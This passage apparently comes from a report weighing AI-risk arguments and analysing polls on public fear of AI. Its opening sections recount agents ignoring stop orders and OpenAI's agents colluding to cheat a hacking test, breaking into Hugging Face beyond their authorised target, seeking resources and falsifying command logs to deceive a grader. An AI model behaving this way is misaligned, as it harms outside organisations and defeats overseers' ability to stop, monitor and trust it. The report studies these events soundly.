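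An agent that obeys anyone's order to stop is easy to sabotage, so some reluctance is sensible. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always obeyed its operator, but it also obeyed most of the planted orders. In 39 percent of the failures on Terminal-Bench 2, the agent remarked that the order looked suspicious, although few of those agents checked the signature. Other failures are harder to excuse. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of failures came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. Kimi K3 responded to the warning about its allowance by hurrying to finish.

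In most of the benchmark failures, the agent simply issued its next command. This is mild disobedience, since continuing to fix a bug is very different from attacking the mechanism that would stop the agent. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' stated reasons may not be the real causes of their behaviour.

The results also bear on Thorstad's case against reading too much into Palisade's quiz. He accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this shows they would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe, which the argument for existential risk depends on. The quiz was a single study of one task and involved no serious harm. Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions, and still clearer instructions helped. The newer study covers 150 tasks and finds failures in all seven models, so one unusual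 quiz or model can no longer explain the problem. But a later version, Grok 4.6, was among the most obedient, and a clear procedure for confirming orders prevented most failures. Both findings support Thorstad. His main point also still holds, because none of these tests put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe.

Even a low failure rate could matter when many agents work at once. If each of 700 agents independently ignored an order to stop 1 percent of the time, about seven would carry on, and the chance that all of them stopped would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1 percent. An operator can end the programs that run the agents without their cooperation, but it first has to notice that something is wrong.

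### What OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published a report on the attack the following month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis covering 7 to 13 July.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent's instructions were to break into a practice target using one particular flaw. The test's makers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be broken into that way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could exchange messages with other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,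 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their records and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead they spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked.

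Soon after the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had only been completing a task and may not have regarded what they did as cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues support his view that there was no malice, but not the suggestion that the agents were unaware of cheating. The agents' written reasoning discussed cheating at length and often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

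LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is therefore only half right. The agents pursued the score OpenAI had told them to pursue, but they broke the rule about how to get it.

Some agents expressed ethical concerns. One refused to join the attack, another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, they found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

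### Did the agents want to survive?

The agents risked their own runs, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive. To learn more about the grader, they recruited other agents for experiments that could ruin the participating agent's task or permanently crash that agent. One agent accepted "permadeath" as the condition for permission to run such an experiment, and went ahead. Others were reluctant but gave in when their peers pressed them.

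This isn't very comforting, because the agents gave up their own chances to help a group that was cheating. The claim that AI systems could overpower people by force of numbers depends on their ability to cooperate, and here hundreds of agents cooperated without anyone arranging it. Some shared passwords and tools that were useless for their own tasks. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which may partly explain the cooperation.

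The incident is also a clear real-world example of instrumental convergence. Investigators used AI software to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking access to the grader or information about it, and 66 as also having a broader interest in obtaining shared computers or passwords. Nobody had given the agents a goal of acquiring resources, but they did so because resources might help with the test.

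The agents also developed ways to falsify the record of the commands they ran. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries, all of them small trials. In their reasoning, the agents meant to deceive a grader they imagined and hardly ever people, but the same techniques could also be used to deceive a human supervisor.

The agents were much less successful at keeping the access they had gained. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their programs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of these agents noticed that their passwords no longer worked and wrote that they would wait. Cutting off access worked at Hugging Face, but OpenAI told the investigators that agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems over the following week.

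These findings warrant caution because Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and they admit they could not rule out that it had misled them.

CyberScoop reports in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the intrusion to its research environment more than two months earlier, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI notes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but those safeguards are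 little help with a model still in the laboratory.

### Other companies' agents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Unless the models recognised that their targets were real and carried on, they caused harm without knowingly disobeying anyone, and these cases are better evidence of careless testing than of disobedience.

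The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published its own incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite it when they say that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. If so, a peculiarity of OpenAI's training can't fully explain the behaviour.

### One set of facts, two readings

LeCun and others who are not alarmed can explain nearly all of this as bad engineering. Developers gave agents impossible tasks and ran them with weak safeguards and security gaps, and in the laboratory a clearer instruction usually ended the resistance. People who fear a takeover see systems that understood a limit and crossed it because that might help with a task. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning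 shot and possibly the last.

Present systems do exceed their authority, sometimes knowingly, and in July they did so on a large scale. This supports the alarmed reading, but it doesn't show that they have a lasting wish for power. The calmer reading is stronger on that question, because the agents at Hugging Face were after a test score and lost their access when people revoked it.

Further tests could change this assessment. Researchers could tell many models, in ordinary settings, that they were about to be shut down, with no unfinished task and no executive to blackmail. Resistance under those conditions would be much better evidence of a drive to survive than Palisade's quiz, while consistent compliance would suggest that Anthropic's result came from the scenario it wrote. Researchers could also give models a single general instruction to respect their operators' intentions, then test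 them in situations that nobody had prepared them for. One participant in the DeepMind discussion predicted that a general instruction would fail where a specific one had worked.

The most useful evidence may come from training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants outsiders to examine, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If developers removed the rewards for cheating and the behaviour disappeared even in unfamiliar settings, that would support LeCun's view that engineers can fix such faults as they find them. If it came back in another form, or disappeared only when the model could detect that it was being tested, the case for stopping AI development would be stronger. The clearest sign of a goal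 that outlasts instructions would be an agent that kept stolen passwords for its own use after its task ended.

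## How attitudes toward machine intelligence are measured

Pollsters have put the share of people who fear that AI will end humanity at anything from 4 to 73 percent. Most of the difference comes from the questions they asked.

The lowest figure comes from Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that asked Americans in April 2023 to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. Three years later, 27 percent of registered voters told the magazine The Argument that AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). When Politico and the polling firm Public First asked people in six countries about the risk that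 AI would destroy humanity, between 55 and 65 percent in each country chose at least a "moderate" risk, according to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax (2026). The highest figure is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question, in paraphrase | Answers counted | Share |
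|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 US adults, volunteers | Which of these is the likeliest cause of human extinction? | AI | 4% |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | How likely is it that AI will make humanity extinct? | Likely | 27% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 9 to 13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults, probability sample | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | High | 33% |
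| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 55–65% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

### Picking one threat or rating each

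Rethink Priorities asked people to choose one threat from a list. Nuclear war was chosen by 42 percent and a pandemic by 8 percent, and fewer chose AI. Someone who thinks nuclear war has a 25 percent chance of ending humanity will choose it whether they put AI's chance at 20 percent or at zero. The answers therefore show which threat people rank first, but not how large they think any of the threats is.

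People are more likely to choose AI when the list is longer and they can pick more than one answer. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three causes, and 16 percent included "robots / artificial intelligence". In the same poll, 3 percent chose a zombie apocalypse. Some of them were presumably joking or clicking carelessly, which is a reason not to read much into a figure as low as 4 percent.

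Rankings can even reverse a difference between groups. In YouGov's poll, which gave respondents three choices, 18 percent of Republicans picked robots or AI, compared with 12 percent of Democrats. When ABC News and its partners asked about AI directly, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The format alone could produce much of this reversal. In YouGov's poll, 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI. Democrats may also have grown more afraid of AI between the two polls.

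Rethink Priorities also asked its respondents to rate the danger, and 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, while 22 percent thought so for the next 50 years. The same people gave AI 4 percent in the ranking, so neither the sample nor the date can explain the difference. In an earlier YouGov poll, which Rethink Priorities was partly trying to replicate, 44 percent called extinction by AI very or somewhat likely. That poll set no time limit, so the figure includes people who think the danger is centuries away.

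### Which answers make the headline

Anyone reporting a rating question has to decide which answers to add together. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent of Americans in Politico's survey thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. A journalist could therefore accurately write that 17, 37 or 63 percent of Americans fear destruction by AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" is a strong word for a majority whose largest group chose "moderate". Across the six countries polled, an average of 12 percent chose "almost certainly".

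Quinnipiac's 73 percent also combines two groups, the 38 percent who were very concerned and the 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. The ABC figure probably combines two answers as well, since *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech account of the poll from iDNES.cz, refers to "high or very high" risks.

The three American results from that autumn are much closer if only the stronger answers are counted: 33 percent saw a high risk, 37 percent a significant risk or near-certainty, and 38 percent were very concerned. These may not be the same people, because someone can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. Rethink Priorities points out that people who say they are "concerned" may mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. Carlsmith, who first put the risk of an AI catastrophe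 at about 5 percent, could truthfully have told Quinnipiac that he was very concerned and told The Argument that extinction was unlikely.

### How much opinion has changed

Answers already varied nearly as much in 2023 as they do across the whole table, which spans three and a half years in which AI improved enormously. Rethink Priorities got its 4 percent in April 2023. In May, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61 percent believed AI could threaten civilisation, a broader fear than extinction. These two polls, about a month apart, differed by 57 points, compared with 69 points for the whole table.

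Comparing similar questions across the years gives contradictory results. In 2023, 46 percent told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, so Quinnipiac's 73 percent suggests a large rise in concern. But the share who called extinction likely appears to have fallen sharply, from 44 percent in YouGov's poll to 27 percent in The Argument's. Americans may have become more concerned about something they consider less likely, though differences in wording and samples are a simpler explanation.

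Recent news can also affect poll results. The Argument finished its interviews about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Politico began its poll the day after Amodei called for a slower pace of development, when warnings about extinction were in the headlines, so some of the fear in that poll may have been temporary.

Pollsters measure change by repeating the same question. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* found that 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society in September 2026, up from 36 percent in August. With about 1,300 people in each poll, chance could produce a difference of nearly four points, so this rise may not be real.

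The method of asking also has to stay the same. Washington Post-Ipsos (2026) warns that it reformatted its questions when it moved from telephone interviews to online questionnaires. People tend to favour the first options when they read a list on a screen and the last ones when they hear it over the phone. To cancel out such effects, AP-NORC (2025) gave half its sample the answers to a question in reverse order. YouGov labels its extinction question a tracker, and later results from that question would show change better than comparisons between the five polls in the table.

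### Asking for a number or an explanation

Words like "likely" and "moderate" mean different things to different people. For example, "a moderate risk of extinction" might mean 5 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. Researchers can avoid this by asking for a probability, but many people find it unnatural to give one. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that some people who answer "50 percent" mean only that they have no idea.

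Averages of such answers can also mislead. If 90 people put the risk of extinction at 1 percent and ten put it at 50 percent, the mean is 5.9 percent, an estimate none of them gave. The median, the middle answer when the answers are ranked, is 1 percent. Anyone comparing the public's estimates with those of experts needs to know whether the figures are means or medians.

People may also hide their views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked its respondents to guess how many Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 percent and the median 13, while 9 percent of respondents said they held that view themselves. Some respondents may have understated their own fear, but people may also overestimate how worried others are.

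Open-ended questions let people describe a fear in their own words. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone, and researchers transcribed and sorted them. When asked how they felt about AI, a third were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation. A few said, without prompting, that even the people building AI didn't seem to be in control of it.

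This is useful evidence about which worries come to mind first, and extinction was not among the most common. But people don't mention everything they believe. Someone also has to decide whether a remark about losing control belongs with fears of extinction or complaints about regulation, so two people sorting the same recordings might produce different percentages.

### Scales for robots and AI

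A careless click or an ambiguous word can distort the answer to a single question. Psychologists therefore often use scales, which combine people's reactions to many related statements into a single score.

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues published the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale in 2006. People rate their agreement with 14 statements from 1 to 5. Six statements are about dealing with robots in person, such as "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot." Five are about society, including "I feel that in the future society will be dominated by robots." The other three are about emotions and have reversed scores, because agreeing with a statement like "I would feel relaxed talking with robots" shows a positive attitude. Each group has its own score, since a person may enjoy chatting with robots and still dread a society run by them.

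Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway published the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale in 2020. Twelve of its statements are favourable ("There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence") and eight are unfavourable ("Artificial Intelligence might take control of people"). They score the two sets separately so that someone who finds AI both useful and sinister doesn't appear indifferent.

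A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results. One common measure of consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form depends on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between people's answers to them, r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Schepman and Rodway reported an alpha of 0.83 for their eight unfavourable statements, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.38 between statements. Two statements with the same correlation would give an alpha of only 0.55. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its statements are only loosely related. Nomura and colleagues found alphas between roughly 0.65 and 0.8 for the three groups of statements in the robot scale, each of which has fewer than eight statements.

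Researchers can also test reliability by asking the same people again. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel that answered single questions about AI in late winter and again in the summer. People's two answers about AI's future effect on the United States had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same position relative to the others. Some people had probably changed their minds, and others may never have had a settled opinion. Yet the national share expecting a negative effect barely moved, from 41.9 to 39.5 percent, because individual changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

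A scale can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what it claims to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is one example. Schepman and Rodway checked validity by comparing people's scores with how comfortable they were with particular uses of AI. Nomura and colleagues introduced people to a robot in a laboratory and found links between their scores and how they behaved towards it. This is better evidence because it compares what people said with what they did, but nervousness near a laboratory robot is weak evidence of how much someone fears an AI system with no body.

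In *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a random sample of 1,541 American adults. They measured fear by combining answers to several questions, such as how afraid people were of robots that make their own decisions and robots that replace workers. About 26 percent had heightened fear. These people also tended to fear loneliness, unemployment and drones, so part of the score may reflect how fearful a person is in general.

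The similarity between Liang and Lee's 26 percent and the share of voters who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll is a coincidence, since a person who fears only for their job can score highly on Liang and Lee's measure. None of the three instruments includes a question about extinction, and they are better suited to finding out who is more afraid than to counting how many people fear extinction.

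### Random samples, volunteers and margins of error

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The ABC poll used an Ipsos panel of this kind. Such panels have to include people who are hard to reach online. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that its own panel operated entirely online for years, providing tablets and data plans, and now conducts some interviews by telephone.

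Volunteer panels are cheaper, but people who choose to join them may differ from everyone else. Pollsters correct for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. The weights in YouGov's August 2025 poll ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, so one person's answers could count nearly a hundred times as much as another's. But weighting by age or education cannot correct for every difference. Volunteers for online surveys are probably more comfortable with computers than other people of the same age and education.

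Rethink Priorities surveyed volunteers from the website Prolific. It estimated how people with different combinations of characteristics would answer, then weighted each estimate by the group's share of the population. It also checked whether relying on internet users had made the public look more worried about AI than it was. If anything, people who seldom went online were more worried, but there were too few of them to change the results much.

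The margin of error shows how far a result might be off because of the luck of the draw. For a share p among n people, the usual margin is

1.96 × √(D × p(1 − p) / n).

Here D is the design effect, which widens the margin of error to account for features such as uneven weights. Annenberg interviewed 1,320 people and had a design effect of 1.67. Its margin of error is largest when p is one half, at about 3.5 percentage points. The survey was as precise as a simple random sample of about 790 people.

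The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection. Narrative Strategies (2026) acknowledges that a traditional margin "does not strictly apply" to its volunteer sample, and gives 3 points as a comparable estimate. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) states a margin of 4.7 points for 1,004 likely voters from web panels, and its opening page does not include that caution. Even errors somewhat larger than these margins could not produce a difference of 69 points.

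### Agreement bias and sponsors' wording

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. This may have affected University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), in which 69.5 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. If everyone responded to both statements, at least 21 percent must have agreed with both, which isn't necessarily contradictory because AI could well have both effects. But the public would have seemed much more pessimistic if the survey had included only the statement about harm.

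One remedy is to mix favourable and unfavourable statements, as Schepman and Rodway do. Another is to make people choose between two positions. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52 percent chose humans while 33 percent chose AI agents. Many of the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of people using AI as a weapon rather than AI acting on its own.

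A poll question that asks people to choose between two policies is fair only if it describes both fairly. In September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI "safely and responsibly" or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Seventy-three percent chose safety and 23 percent chose staying ahead, but hardly anyone would say they were against responsibility. A question that set a specific safety rule against a specific loss of American advantage would test support for safety more rigorously.

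Background information in a question can also influence people's answers. In a 2023 poll, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9 percent of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that phrase, and 48 percent expected more good than harm. A thinking computer is easier to imagine as an enemy, but the phrase may not explain the whole difference, because Rethink Priorities also offered a wider range of answers. When Rethink Priorities mentioned that some technology leaders opposed a pause in AI research, 51 percent supported a pause, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's versions of the question, most of which mentioned no opposition.

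Sponsors with a cause have a reason to choose wording that favors it. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which a campaign group published, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" and gave nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes, but a person who thinks such uses are possible and very unlikely could also say yes. Slingshot Strategies introduced a question about jobs by quoting an AI executive who said the technology could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, then asked how this made people feel. Forty-eight percent expressed fear or firm opposition to replacing workers. That figure measures people's reaction to an alarming prediction much more than how they felt before they heard it.

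Leaving out a "don't know" option can create opinions too. When Tech Oversight Project (2026), another campaign group, asked about technology executives and offered "no opinion" as an answer, 44 percent chose it for OpenAI's Sam Altman. In March 2026, 53 percent told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. Rethink Priorities worries that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may elicit "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot.

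### Fear without political priority

The Argument also asked voters which issues mattered most to them, and only 6 percent put AI in their top two. In total, 27 percent of voters called extinction by AI likely, made up of a quarter of all voters who left AI out of their top two and about 2 percent who included it. Roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction therefore gave AI priority, compared with about 5 percent of everybody else. These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but in this poll, believing that AI would probably wipe out humanity hardly affected whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

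Jain's headline, that these voters don't care, goes too far. A list of two issues, like a ranking of threats, doesn't measure how worried voters are about AI. A voter who can't pay the rent may put prices and housing first and still be seriously worried about AI. Voters may also leave AI off the list because they expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician could prevent it.

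Still, other evidence suggests that the fear is often shallow. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, and 72 percent said only a little or not at all. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely linked to worry than believing in extinction was. People can imagine losing a job and may be able to prepare for it, but extinction is abstract and they can do little about it.

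Jain argues that the danger will remain theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares this to the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had shown that overturning the ruling would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. If he is right, the 6 percent figure is a poor forecast of how voters would behave after an AI disaster.

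Pollsters could learn more about how strong the fear is by asking what people would give up because of it. Quinnipiac did this in part when it asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent were in favour. But most people would not notice any loss from slower development, so their answers to a question that mentioned a higher tax or a delayed medicine would be better evidence of how strong their fear is.

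## What the public says about the pace and direction of AI

How much people fear extinction is a poor guide to what they want done about AI, so pollsters also ask them directly what they want, most often in the United States. Large majorities of Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under outside supervision, but far fewer want its development to stop.

### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when 3,488 adults answered.

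| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the following summer. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the 2021 question was worded differently. The 2022 question had the same wording as later ones, so wording cannot explain the jump. Since 2023 the share has stayed within two points, roughly the margin of error. Americans have therefore become more concerned over five years, but not over the last three.

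Overall concern held steady between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

Unlike Pew, Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes toward AI improved before worsening again. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved for two years before falling from 31 to 27 percent. Pew may have missed the improvement because it asks about feelings. A person can be uneasy about AI and still think it does as much good as harm, which was the view of 52 percent in Gallup's latest survey.

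In Gallup's surveys, the share of people under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Worry about jobs is a likely reason, since the share of this age group who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways, though people who already dislike AI may be more likely to believe it will take jobs.

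### Too fast

In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24 to 28 September, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

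OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between those two surveys, but the surveys are too different to show whether opinion changed over the summer. Sixteen percent of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while the three answers about pace account for 99 percent of AP-NORC's. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75 percent said "too quickly".

Public support for slowing AI development predates the incidents of 2026. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 voters, described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, sponsored the poll. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, a smaller majority of 55 percent called a slowdown a good thing.

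### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the other answers available. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a poll asking only whether people favoured a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which called for a pause in 2023, also measured support for one without offering alternatives. A poll in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* made people choose between a ban and no regulation. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do.

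| Poll | Date and sample | Choice, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025, 1,509 US adults | Favour or oppose a temporary pause on systems that can outperform people at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025, US adults | Support an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Just under two thirds support |
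| Transformer | 19 to 21 January 2025, 1,228 Americans | Ban more powerful systems, or have no regulation | 48% ban, 18% no regulation |
| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026, over 2,000 people in each of six countries | Support a pause | 45–51% support |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

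People who want a slowdown may support a pause if a poll offers no other restraint. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down and stopping as separate answers, more people chose slowing down. Together, the two answers drew 77 percent, close to the 72 percent who wanted a slowdown in 2023. A CBS News poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026, likewise found that very few wanted to stop AI completely.

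Even Quinnipiac's 30 percent wanted to stop only until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* came closer to measuring support for a permanent ban. In it, 17 percent thought nobody should ever develop AI as capable as human experts, and another 40 percent wanted a halt until it was safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, the institute's headline figure of 64 percent combines people who would wait for scientific agreement on safety with people who would never allow it. Only 5 percent wanted either kind of AI as quickly as possible.

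The Transformer poll also shows how much a moderate option matters. When people could choose compulsory safety measures and government approval before release, 73 percent did, and 7 percent preferred no regulation. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, drew a similar conclusion from a 2024 poll. He said in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* that people did not see stopping AI as an option but thought it risky to let the industry do as it liked.

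Common Dreams reports that more than two thirds of likely voters in a September 2026 Data for Progress poll agreed with Sanders and Casar's proposal. A voter who wanted the proposal's new regulator but not its ban on superintelligence might still have agreed with the whole package.

### Why "most people oppose AI" is wrong

Opposing the present pace of AI is different from opposing the technology. In a February and March survey of 1,330 adult citizens, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), only 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next decade. But 57 percent expected it to help medical research. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 52.1 percent supported industry funding for AI research. More people in that survey thought AI in science and technology would improve the average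 person's life (45.4 percent) than make it worse (34.9 percent).

Support for AI in healthcare also depends on the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans were most willing to let AI translate for patients and least willing to let it decide insurance claims. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. People were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative work if a human reviewed the results.

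Most people want the AI industry to be supervised. In one Gallup survey, 97 percent thought AI safety should be subject to rules, and 72 percent wanted independent experts to test systems for safety. Only 16 percent thought each company should write its own rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for such measures, but an off switch would probably be popular under any fair wording of the question.

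It is less clear whom people would trust to provide this supervision. In the Pew survey that Gottfried and colleagues describe, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted to slow down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when voters in a Fox News poll had to choose, 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. However, neither this question nor a similar one from Reuters/Ipsos specified the downsides of developing AI carefully.

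### Data centres

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. Opposition was 65 percent in a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Annenberg's neutral option may explain much of the gap, since 70 percent of its respondents who took a side were opposed. The wording may also have contributed, because Quinnipiac asked specifically about an AI data centre.

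By the end of September, nearly three quarters were opposed, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). That suggests a rise of nearly ten points in six months, although WSHU describes the later respondents as voters, who may differ from adults in general. Opponents included 85 percent of Democrats, 76 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans. So the White House's plan to speed up permits is unpopular even in the president's own party, at least when the building would be nearby.

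In the March poll, 72 percent cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people fear AI.

### Party, sex and age

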